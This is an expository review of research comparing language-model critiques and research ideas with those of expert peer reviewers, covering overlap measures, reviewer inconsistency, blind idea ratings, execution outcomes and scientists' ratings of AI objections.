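# Novelty, depth and diversity of language-model objections compared with those of expert critics

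## Terms, measures and the expert baseline

Language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text to write new text, can produce a long list of objections to a research paper, grant proposal or policy plan within minutes. Experts work more slowly, but scientific journals and conferences depend on them for peer review, in which specialists criticise a manuscript before an editor or committee decides whether to publish it. Researchers have begun to compare the two kinds of criticism, asking whether a model's objections to a document are new, whether they address its central points, and whether several models find different problems or the same ones. Most of the evidence comes from peer review and from studies of research ideas, and these studies differ in how they define and calculate the same terms.

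### What counts as an objection

An objection is one claim that one specific thing in a document is wrong, missing or weak. A review is a set of objections. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, use nearly the same unit, a single criticism of one aspect of a paper, and Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, counts problems that each need one fix. Referees write in paragraphs, which can be split in different ways. A complaint that a sample is small, unrepresentative and badly described could count as one objection or three, and every rate calculated afterwards depends on that choice. Kim and colleagues split the human reviews by hand, following the referees' own bullet points, numbering and paragraph breaks. Gusev used a language model to split the reviews and checked a sample against human labels.

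Four properties of an objection are easy to confuse. An objection is correct if the problem it describes exists in the document. It is novel if neither the authors nor anyone else on the panel, meaning all the critics who review the same document, had already raised it, so novelty depends on who is on the panel. (A research idea is novel if it differs from existing work.) Depth is how far an objection bears on the document's central claims, as opposed to its presentation or minor details. An objection is decisive if it is correct and would change the decision that the document supports. A deep objection may be correct without being decisive. For example, a critic may show that the central estimate in a funding proposal is a third too high, and the project may still be worth the money.

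Kim and colleagues report an objection that was deep but incorrect. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, reviewed a paper projecting future air pollution in China and objected that it did not correct for climate models' known underestimation of fine particles in heavily polluted regions. Such an omission would matter a great deal to the projections, but the manuscript makes the correction, with an equation and a calibration against measured pollution, and the expert who checked the objection could cite the lines. The same study also includes a correct objection that lacked depth. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, objected that a particle-physics paper did not document its analysis choices well enough for outsiders to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, keeps such material in-house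 and the field does not expect authors to publish it.

### How an AI critic works

An AI critic is a language model given instructions (a prompt) to find problems in a document. Because models usually choose their words partly at random, a second run on the same document tends to give a somewhat different list. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a very simple critic. Software extracts the text from a paper's PDF and joins the title, abstract, captions and main text to a fixed prompt, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, writes the whole review in one pass. Kim and colleagues also gave their models tools to open supplementary files, run the paper's code and search the web, but blocked publishers' sites so that the models could not find the published paper or its reviews. Their prompt limits the model to five objections,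 in order of importance, and excludes minor ones. The human referees had no such limit, so a difference between the model's list and a referee's may come from the prompt rather than from a difference in judgement.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose critic A raises 8 objections to a document, critic B raises 5, and one objection appears on both lists. Researchers can measure this overlap in at least three ways.

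| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matching pairs | 1 match out of 8 × 5 = 40 possible pairs | 2.5% |
| Overlap coefficient | 1 shared objection ÷ 5, the length of the shorter list | 20% |
| Coverage of A by B | 1 shared objection ÷ 8, the length of A's list | 12.5% |

The share of matching pairs is the proportion of all possible pairings of A's objections with B's in which both objections make the same point. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared objections by the length of the shorter list. Coverage is the share of one critic's objections that another critic, or a whole panel, also raises. It depends on direction, so B covers 12.5% of A's list while A covers 20% of B's. The Jaccard index, which Liang and colleagues report as a check, divides the number of shared objections by the number of distinct ones, here 1 in 12, or about 8%. Because the same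 two critics can have "20% overlap" by one measure and "2.5% overlap" by another, overlap figures from different papers cannot show which critics agree more unless both papers state their denominators.

The share of matching pairs is the easiest of the three to misread, because it falls as lists grow even when coverage stays the same. If two critics each raise n objections and the matches are one to one, the share of matching pairs equals the coverage divided by n. Two lists of 8 with 2 objections in common have 25% coverage and 3.1% matching pairs. If the lists grow to 16 with 4 in common, coverage is still 25%, but the share of matching pairs falls to 1.6%. In the Nature-family journals that Kim and colleagues studied, human reviews had 25.8% coverage and about 3% matching pairs. Human reviews in that study averaged 8.8 objections, while the AI reviews, which were capped at five, averaged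 4.2, so at equal coverage two AI critics would show roughly twice the share of matching pairs that two humans do.

The overlap coefficient has a different weakness. It can overstate agreement when one list is short. Gusev notes that a value of 100% means only that the longer list contains the shorter one. If B had raised only the shared objection, the coefficient would rise from 20% to 100%, although B would still cover just one of A's eight points. Gusev therefore also counts shared problems at fixed list sizes, and the main results keep their direction.

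All three measures also need a rule for when two objections are the same. Kim and colleagues separate the target of an objection from its criticism. For example, if one referee complains that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another that its colours are hard to tell apart, their objections share a target but not a criticism. Counting a shared target as a match gives far more agreement than requiring the same criticism. There are usually too many pairs for people to compare by hand, so most recent studies use a model judge, a language model that does the matching, and the choice of judge also affects the result. When Gusev ran four different models over the same sample of reviews, with each model extracting and grouping the objections itself, the average overlap between two reviews of one paper ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%.

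### How far experts agree with one another

To judge whether an AI critic agrees with experts too little, we need to know how much experts agree with each other. In "But the reviewers are making different criticisms of my paper!" (1990), Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg reported that two independent reviews of the same manuscript typically had no critical point in common.

Later counts also find that most of one expert's objections do not appear in another's review, though the amount of overlap varies a great deal with the method. Gusev counted objections in reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, a review contained about 7 objections, and a third review of a paper added about 6 that the other two had not raised. Two reviews shared about half an objection on average, which implies that one referee covered about 7% of another's list. These numbers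 had barely changed by 2023. Liang and colleagues, using ICLR reviews from about the same period, put the overlap between two human referees at 35.25%, and at 28.58% for Nature-family journals. The fivefold gap between the two ICLR figures probably has more to do with how the studies extract, count and match objections than with the referees. Liang and colleagues also found that human referees overlapped least on the papers that ICLR accepted as talks and most on the ones it rejected, presumably because weak papers have more obvious faults.

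Experts also reach different verdicts. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) ran the 2014 experiment as programme chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of the 166 papers that went through both committees, both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. On average, each committee therefore rejected about half the papers the other accepted. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on 882 papers, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report almost the same result in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, and each rejected on average 50.6% of what the other accepted. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would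 have disagreed on 35.1%, so the actual rate of disagreement was closer to chance than to zero. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the noise in ICLR reviewing from 2017 to 2025 without sending papers to two committees, tests its simulated committees against both experiments.

Part of the disagreement is a matter of taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each referee's score as the sum of a quality that all referees see in the paper, the referee's general leniency or harshness, and an opinion of the paper that no other referee shares. After they removed leniency, shared quality and private opinion accounted for about equal amounts of the variation (1.28 and 1.27 in their units). Asking referees about one quality at a time does not seem to help much. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* compares the first two referees of theoretical articles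 in a physics journal and finds correlations of 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigour. These are scores of whole papers, though, and two referees can raise the same objection and weigh it differently.

The 2021 experiment gives some idea of how often the committees disagreed because they weighed a paper differently. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. They received responses on 99 of 203 papers, and 48% of the responses called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement behind it. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work. The conference treated an objection as decisive if it identified a "fatal flaw", for example an error in a major result that the authors could not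 easily fix. It accepted a paper that only one committee had accepted unless the other had found such a flaw. This rule excluded four papers that a full committee of specialists had recommended, and in two more cases the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal.

If a study took one referee's review as the answer key and marked every other objection as an error, a second human referee would do badly. At the 25.8% coverage of the Nature-family reviews, about three quarters of that referee's points would count as mistakes. Disagreement with one expert therefore does not show that an AI critic is wrong, and the fair comparison is with how well another expert would have done. Disagreement also does not show that the AI critic has seen something the expert missed, so somebody has to check the objection against the document. That check is needed even when critics agree, because, as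 Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that picked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

Researchers have compared AI critics with experts in several ways. In blind ratings, experts score research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Scientists have also judged the objections in human and AI reviews one by one. Other studies compare whole reviews, for instance by measuring how much of the referees' criticism a model's review covers. Some tests score critics on whether they find known errors, including ones that researchers planted. Researchers also measure overlap among AI critics by counting how often several models, or several runs of one model, raise the same objections. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends grants, has used AI to criticise its own research. Work on objections to strategy and policy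 documents is the closest to the case where one good objection ought to stop a plan, but there is much less of it than there is on scientific papers.

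## Blind ratings of AI and expert research ideas

The largest blind comparisons of models with experts concern proposals for new research. They are still relevant to AI critics because readers of an unfamiliar objection, like readers of an unfamiliar idea, have to decide how much credit to give an untested claim.

### The 2024 comparison

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both but didn't review their own. The writers had published 12 papers on average, and most were PhD students. They had ten days to submit a proposal and spent an average of five and a half hours on it. Each received $300, and the five with the best-rated ideas earned another $1,000.

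All the ideas were about prompting, meaning new ways to word or structure the instructions given to a language model. Si and colleagues chose this field because testing such ideas takes little computing power. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or computer code, and the team generated an AI idea on the same topic, so neither set of ideas could benefit from more fashionable topics. Both sets followed the same template, with sections for the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan.

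The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024 and has since been replaced several times, so the results describe what models could do then. The model first searched a database of scientific papers for up to 120 relevant ones. It then wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, using a prompt that contained a few abstracts, the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. After software had removed near-duplicates, the model ranked the remaining ideas in a five-round tournament, picking the better of two at a time. Si and colleagues had tested this ranking method on submissions to the ICLR conference, where the model picked the accepted paper over a rejected one 71.4% of the time. The reviewers received the top-ranked ideas and another 49 that the first author chose by hand from the model's output, only 17 of which the model had also chosen.

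Reviewers might have recognised a model's prose, so a language model rewrote every proposal in the same style and format, and the first author checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small test, expert judges then did no better than chance at telling AI ideas from human ones. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews and scored each idea from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was statistically significant whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas also scored higher on excitement (5.19 against 4.55), but that difference was not significant when each idea counted once. They scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall scores were almost equal, at 4.85 for the AI ideas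 and 4.68 for the human ideas, while the hand-picked AI ideas scored 5.34.

The AI ideas' advantage in novelty is real but modest. Individual reviews varied by about 1.8 points around the average, so if the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random review of an AI idea would have given a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time. The study also compared the model's best ideas with researchers' ordinary ones. Of the 49 writers, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model had thousands of attempts per topic. This fairly reflects how people would use a model, since extra attempts cost almost nothing, but it does not show how the model's ideas compare with an expert's best.

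The reviewers did not agree much on which ideas were good. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half to pick the top and bottom quarter of the ideas. The other half agreed with those picks 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for reviews of finished papers at ICLR. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalyses 98 of the ideas and puts the correlation between two halves of the reviewers at 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. With this much noise, the score of any single idea means little, but averages over dozens of ideas can still show that one group scores higher than another.

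Reviewers' overall scores correlated closely with excitement (0.85) and fairly closely with novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Their written comments suggest which feasibility problems the scores left out. They often found the AI ideas vague about how a step would work. One reviewer, for example, could not see how to compute the weighted sum in a stage called "Constellation Formation". Other AI ideas used datasets that did not fit the question, or called for retraining a model with 176 billion parameters. The human ideas tended to stay closer to existing work, and one reviewer wrote that a human idea would not be groundbreaking "but it will probably work".

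### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

To find out which ideas worked, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each from the earlier experiment. The model had written 24 of these ideas and people the other 19. Participants named their preferred topics, and the team randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics without revealing its source. Participants had three months and spent an average of 103 hours writing the code, running the experiments and reporting them in a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code blind, with four or five per project.

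| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement and 1.88 on effectiveness, while the human ideas' scores barely changed. Afterwards the human ideas had the higher average on every measure. This reversal is uncertain, because none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. The human ideas are significantly ahead on most measures if every review counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, since that difference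 was significant on all four measures even with only 43 projects.

Part of the gap between the two falls in excitement may be luck in which ideas were drawn. The 24 AI ideas had scored 5.65 on excitement beforehand, against 5.18 for all 49 of the model's top-ranked ideas, and the 19 human ideas had scored slightly below the human average. If those differences were entirely noise, they would account for up to about a third of the gap, and the rest would still be large.

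The fall in novelty scores is the strangest of these results, because carrying out a method does not make it less new. Similar papers could have appeared in the meantime, but they should have lowered the scores of the human ideas too. Perhaps reviewers check earlier work more carefully when they judge a finished paper. Novelty scores for untested ideas may also partly reflect enthusiasm, since reviewers' novelty and excitement scores in the 2024 ratings had a correlation of 0.72.

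Si and colleagues considered whether the people who carried out the ideas had damaged them. These people made about three changes to each idea, human or AI. In six AI projects they replaced a planned evaluation by human judges with an automatic one, which removed something reviewers had liked, but leaving out those projects did not change the conclusions. Si and colleagues put more weight on a difference between reviewing untested ideas and reviewing finished projects. Reviewers of an untested idea often score it on the assumption that the method will work. One called an AI idea a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", and added that it was entirely possible they would not be. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and one marked down an AI idea because it barely improved on a basic prompt. Reviewers at this stage also noticed missing comparisons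 and high computing costs, which had hardly come up before. On most measures, scores for the untested ideas were only weakly related to scores for the finished projects, and the more exciting AI proposals tended, if anything, to do worse.

### Newer models

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, come closest to repeating the comparison with newer models. They had six models write research proposals in four areas of computer science from the literature available up to the end of 2025. Eleven experienced reviewers, who did not know which documents were AI-written, then scored 96 AI proposals and 96 papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 45 for contribution and the papers 54. The gap was smallest for presentation (58 against 63) and largest for expected success (50 against 71).

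These results do not overturn the 2024 finding on novelty. Reviewers did not score novelty itself, and the human ideas came from papers that had already tested them in experiments, not from proposals written in an afternoon. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive versions, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better. The blinding also largely failed. Reviewers guessed that a model was the author in 86% of reviews of AI proposals, though they also did so in about 39% of reviews of the papers.

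However, the pattern across the qualities fits the execution study. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the highest-rated of the six, beat the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution but trailed them by 9 points on expected success. Zhong and colleagues also asked whether proposals with no counterpart among the 2026 papers might be good directions that researchers had overlooked. The reviewers did not think so, and the gap in expected success was 26 points for these proposals, compared with 15 for proposals that matched a real paper.

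Because expert reviews are expensive, many researchers have turned to model judges. Results from 2024 gave little reason to trust these judges on ideas. The best one that Si and colleagues tried agreed with the human ranking 53.3% of the time, slightly less than the reviewers agreed with each other. *Ideation Arena* (2026) draws on more than 6,000 blind comparisons by active researchers and finds that 14 newer models still diverge from the researchers' judgments, especially on feasibility. In *HindSight* (2026), ideas that a model judge rated as more novel were less likely to match later published papers (a correlation of −0.29 over 200 ideas). Some of this is expected, because a very unusual idea is unlikely to match anybody's later paper, but the result does not support using a model's novelty score as a sign of promise. However, *Ground, Iterate, Trace* reports correlations of 0.36 to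 0.38 between a panel of model judges and the experts' average novelty ratings, which is respectable given how little the experts agree among themselves.

### Whether AI ideas cluster

Rating ideas one at a time cannot show whether a model keeps having the same idea, and each reviewer read only two to seven proposals, too few to notice. Si and colleagues found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote on each topic were distinct. They converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Texts that mean nearly the same thing have a similarity close to 1. The exact count depends on the threshold. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling, and the running total of distinct ideas levelled off, even though the model could see the titles of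 its earlier ideas.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) examined what models converge on. The researchers used a language model to extract the central idea of each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, along with four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed a new idea. Another model labelled every idea, human or AI, by the kind of gap that motivated it, such as a missing explanation, a lack of evidence, a risk of failure, or unconnected literatures. On a sample of 150 papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

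Only 12.1% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate literatures or methods, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the nine models. Similarly, 5.1% of the human ideas proposed methods that relied mainly on merging existing approaches, compared with 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the sentences for two of the models and in about 2% of the human ones. Human ideas more often replaced one component of a method or separated two things that earlier work had confused. Turning on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, raised the share of ideas that started from a need to connect literatures or methods from 49.7% to 71.1% for one model and from 52.2% to 59.1% for another.

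There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Chen and colleagues told the models to look for gaps across the papers they received, which encourages combining ideas, although they saw the same preference with other wordings. The human ideas were also finished products. The researchers had not started from a handful of abstracts, and they had months of experiments and conversations in which to replace an obvious combination with something better. The comparison is therefore between a model's first proposal and an idea a researcher had revised at length, and it would be surprising if the two were similar in kind.

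In tasks other than generating research ideas, some experiments find AI ideas less novel than human ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas that MBA students had produced for a course in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4. The task was to invent a product for college students that would sell for $50 or less. People of college age rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and the average purchase probability was 46% to 49% for the AI ideas and 40% for the students' ideas. Of the 40 most popular ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. A separate group rated the students' ideas as more novel, at 40.6% compared with 36.7% for GPT-4 with the basic prompt and 36.1% when the prompt included successful past ideas. The AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

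The same authors review earlier experiments, which also had mixed results on novelty. Boussioux and colleagues (2024) compared AI solutions with people's entries in a contest for sustainable business ideas and found the AI solutions more viable but less novel. Joosten and colleagues (2024) found AI ideas for packaging more novel than those of professionals, but only one expert judged them. The evidence that AI makes ideas more alike is more consistent. In creative writing, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that help from AI improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people used ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as thinking of gifts, and found that it also made their ideas more similar. Terwiesch and colleagues also analysed data from four studies, including their own, and found the AI ideas less diverse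 in all four.

The disagreement over novelty probably has several causes. Raters compared the ideas with different things. An NLP researcher compares a proposal with the literature, and 80 of the 298 reviews in the 2024 experiment linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new, whereas a consumer compares a gadget with products seen in shops. The AI ideas also went through different amounts of selection. Reviewers of research proposals saw the best of thousands, but GPT-4's product ideas were its unselected responses to a prompt that did not ask for novelty. The kind of combination that models favour may matter as well. A new pairing of two prompting techniques will look novel to a reviewer, while the obvious combinations of household goods are often already on sale. This would also explain how AI research ideas can be rated as more novel individually and still be repetitive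 as a set.

However, the range of ideas varies with the model and how it is used. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 98.8% of the concepts in a pool of 990 human ideas were unique, compared with 47.8% in a pool of the same size from OpenAI's GPT-4o with its default settings. Giving the model varied personas and asking it to reason step by step raised its share of unique concepts above the human one, although the human pool still scored higher on a second measure. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, and that pooling ideas from several companies' models, or generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100, brought the range close to the human level.

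*IDEAFix* (2026) finds that models from different companies tend to propose the same digital and technological solutions, and that better prompts make individual ideas more unusual but do not make the whole set much more diverse. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), where the task was to write metaphors, every pool from models imitating different writers was less diverse than every human pool. Making the models' word choices more random increased diversity but made the metaphors less fluent.

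### From ideas to objections

Findings about research ideas apply only partly to objections. The largest difference is how much work it takes to find out whether the model is right. Testing a research idea took about 100 hours, but many objections are claims about what a document contains, which a reader can check by looking. When Claude Opus 4.5 complained that an air-pollution paper had left out a correction, the expert could refute it by pointing to the lines where the correction appears. Discovering whether an objection of this kind is as good as it sounds should take much less work.

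Until someone checks an objection's premise, though, readers can easily assume it is true, just as the reviewers of untested ideas assumed that the proposals would work. Suppose a critic writes that a plan to hand out free water filters will achieve little because most households already boil their water. The objection is strong only if most households do. A reader who rates its depth before checking this is mostly rating how it sounds. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) gives some idea of how often text alone misleads. A judge compared 26 blind pairs, each made up of the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. Reading only the final text, the judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. Giving the judge access to a literature search did not prevent this.

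Some objections are predictions that cannot be checked against the document, for example that a rival will respond, that a government will withdraw its permission or that a programme will not work at ten times the size. Testing them may take longer than testing a research idea. Strategy documents, which a later section covers, attract more such objections than scientific papers do.

Novelty means something different for an idea and for an objection, so high novelty ratings for AI ideas are not evidence that AI critics find problems that experts miss. The evidence on clustering is more relevant to objections. If 4,000 requests produced about 200 distinct ideas, asking one model for a longer list of objections will probably produce a larger share of repeats, though a document gives a critic more specific material than a broad topic does. The studies of overlap address whether different AI critics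 also repeat one another.

Terwiesch and colleagues argue that in product development the best idea matters more than the average one, so it is better to generate many ideas of widely varying quality and discard the bad ones. Similarly, somebody deciding whether a plan should go ahead may need only one decisive objection. But while Terwiesch and colleagues treat bad ideas as harmless because a company can always discard them, a reader usually has to check an objection before knowing that it is bad. If a model produces 60 objections to a plan and an expert needs 20 minutes to check each one, finding the decisive one could take 20 hours.

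## Scientists' ratings of individual objections

In an earlier comparison of AI and human criticism, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write objections to papers and to match them with the referees' objections. They also surveyed more than 300 researchers about GPT-4's feedback on their own manuscripts. Neither the matching nor the survey shows whether a particular objection is right.

In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual objections to 82 papers. The objections came from the journals' official referees and from three AI critics, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

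### How the scientists rated the objections

The papers appeared in *Nature* and its sister journals between 2020 and 2025, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. They cover the physical sciences (38 papers), biology (30) and health (14). Kim and colleagues chose papers whose referee reports were public and whose authors had posted the manuscript before review, so the AI critics read the same version as the referees. The raters included 23 faculty members and 9 PhD students, and each chose papers they felt qualified to judge.

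The scientist first decided whether each objection's main point was correct and clearly stated, and had to answer no if in any doubt. If the objection was correct, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2. A score of 2 meant the objection was insightful and would help improve the paper, 1 meant it was worth keeping but minor, like one about a typo, and 0 meant the review would be better without it. If the objection scored at least 1, the scientist also decided whether it had enough evidence. An objection passed all three tests if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

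Because each rating depends on the one before, the average significance score covers only correct objections. A critic could make many false claims and still have a high average if its few correct objections were significant. The share of all objections that pass all three tests avoids this problem.

A second scientist rated the 908 objections to 27 of the papers to test how much the ratings depend on the rater. The two scientists agreed on correctness for 85.8% of objections and on evidence for 88.0%, but on significance for only 59.9%. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.82 for correctness, 0.86 for evidence and 0.44 for significance. Kim and colleagues describe the agreement on significance as moderate.

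The high agreement on correctness is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable than it seems, because most objections were correct. Of the 165 objections that at least one of the two scientists marked as incorrect, both marked only 36 as incorrect. Whether an objection was marked incorrect therefore depended heavily on who rated it, perhaps because the instructions also counted unclear wording as a failure. Scientists agreed more about which AI objections were incorrect than about which human ones were, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.47 for the AI objections and 0.12 for the human ones.

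The ratings were also not blind. The form asked scientists to compare "AI Reviewer 1" and the other AI critics with the human referees, and the AI objections had a fixed layout of a claim followed by quotations and comments. Distrust of AI could have lowered the AI critics' ratings, and the neat presentation could have raised them. The layout probably helped their evidence ratings, since their prompt required quotations and the referees had no such instruction.

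### Correctness and significance

After rating the objections to a paper, each scientist named the paper's best and worst referees. The table compares these referees with the AI critics, using averages over papers.

| Critic | Correct | Significance of correct objections (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
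| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI critics were wrong about twice as often as the best referee (14% to 18% of objections, compared with 8%), but scientists rated their correct objections as more significant. They gave the top score to 68% of GPT-5.2's correct objections and 53% of the best referee's. These differences partly cancel out in the last column, where GPT-5.2 is clearly ahead of the best referee, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro are ahead by margins small enough to be due to chance. All three did better than the worst referee. When the scientists compared whole reviews, which the next section covers, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best referee's in 48.6% of their assessments.

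The AI critics' prompt, which asked for at most five major objections, accounts for some of their lead. Referees also list typos, ask questions and suggest extra references, which lowers their average. In total, though, scientists passed more of the best referees' objections on all three tests, 544 compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's (objections to papers with two raters count twice), or about 5.0 per assessment compared with 2.4. GPT-5.2's list was a better use of a reader's time, but the best referee's would have been more useful to an author who wanted to fix as many real problems as possible.

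A fairer comparison would ask referees to pick their five most important objections, or remove the limit for the AI critics. In a later test, Kim and colleagues raised the limit from 5 objections to 15 and had a model judge the objections instead of scientists. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, went from an average of 3.6 objections per paper to 7.4, and the share that passed did not fall. This suggests that the limit did not inflate the AI critics' results very much, although the model judge gave OpenAI's models generous scores, as the benchmark scores below show.

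The significance score is only a rough measure of depth, and it does not measure whether an objection is decisive. An objection scores 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, but many such improvements would not change an editor's decision. Decisive objections are also rare in this sample because journals eventually accepted all 82 papers, so the study cannot show how well AI critics recognise a paper that should be rejected. The AI critics' higher significance scores mean that their objections were less often trivial, but do not show that the critics were better at finding fatal flaws.

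### Objections that no referee raised

About a quarter of the AI objections (26.0%) had no counterpart in any referee's review. Scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, about the same as for AI objections that a referee had also raised (84.4%). The new objections were somewhat less likely to pass all three tests (48.1% compared with 54.8%) because fewer of them received the top score for significance. About one AI objection in eight was therefore new and passed all three tests. The three AI critics together produced about 13 objections per paper, so one or two per paper met this standard, and fewer after removing repeats.

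However, another human referee would probably have added more new objections than an AI critic did. In the 53 papers with three referees and three AI reviews, 45% of the referees' objections had no counterpart in the other two referees' reviews. The comparison is imperfect because AI objections were checked against up to three referees' reviews and human objections against only two. Even so, the 26% figure is evidence that the AI critics mostly found objections already in the referees' reports and added a smaller number of good ones.

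The number of AI objections counted as new also depends on GPT-5.4, the model that judged which objections matched. Kim and colleagues tested it on 164 pairs of objections with known answers. It missed 9 of the 70 true matches and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 other pairs (3.2%). They adjusted their results for these errors, but this is harder to do for coverage than for the share of matching pairs. On a paper with three referees, the judge compares each AI objection with about 26 human ones. If each comparison had an independent 3.2% chance of a false match, an objection with no real counterpart would have a 57% chance of at least one. Most real pairs are probably easier to tell apart than the test pairs, so the true chance should be lower. Kim and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the share of new objections runs from 15.9% to 34.5%.

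The models may also have seen the referee reports during training. Some of the papers and their reports had been public for years, and blocking the publishers' sites could not remove what the models had already learned. A model that had learned from those reports would appear to agree with the referees more than it really did.

### How much of the referees' criticism the AI critics covered

Each AI critic covered about 27% of a referee's objections, compared with 25.8% for a second referee. The AI critic made about half as many objections as the second referee, so each of its objections was more likely to match one of the first referee's. AI critics also addressed the same parts of the paper as a referee more often than a second referee did. One AI critic addressed the target of 64.2% of a referee's objections, whether or not it made the same criticism, compared with 43.8% for a second referee.

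Three AI critics together addressed the parts of the paper targeted by 83.0% of the referees' objections, but raised only 46.3% of the specific criticisms. They did better on the referees' best objections, those that had passed all three tests. Together they covered 59.2% of these, compared with 36.3% for one AI critic.

The second and third AI critics added less than they would have if the three had matched the referees' objections independently. Together, the three covered 46.3% of those objections instead of about 61%. Some of this shortfall would occur with any group of critics, because some problems are easier to see than others, but the AI critics also repeated one another.

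### Repetition among the AI critics

Kim and colleagues found that 20.9% of pairs of objections from two different AI critics made the same criticism of the same target, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two referees and 5.1% of pairs from a referee and an AI critic. The AI critics' shorter lists would roughly double the match rate, but their rate was about six times the referees'. The estimate for referees is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0% to 7.7%, but the interval for the AI critics starts at 16.2%, so there is little doubt that the AI critics' objections were more alike.

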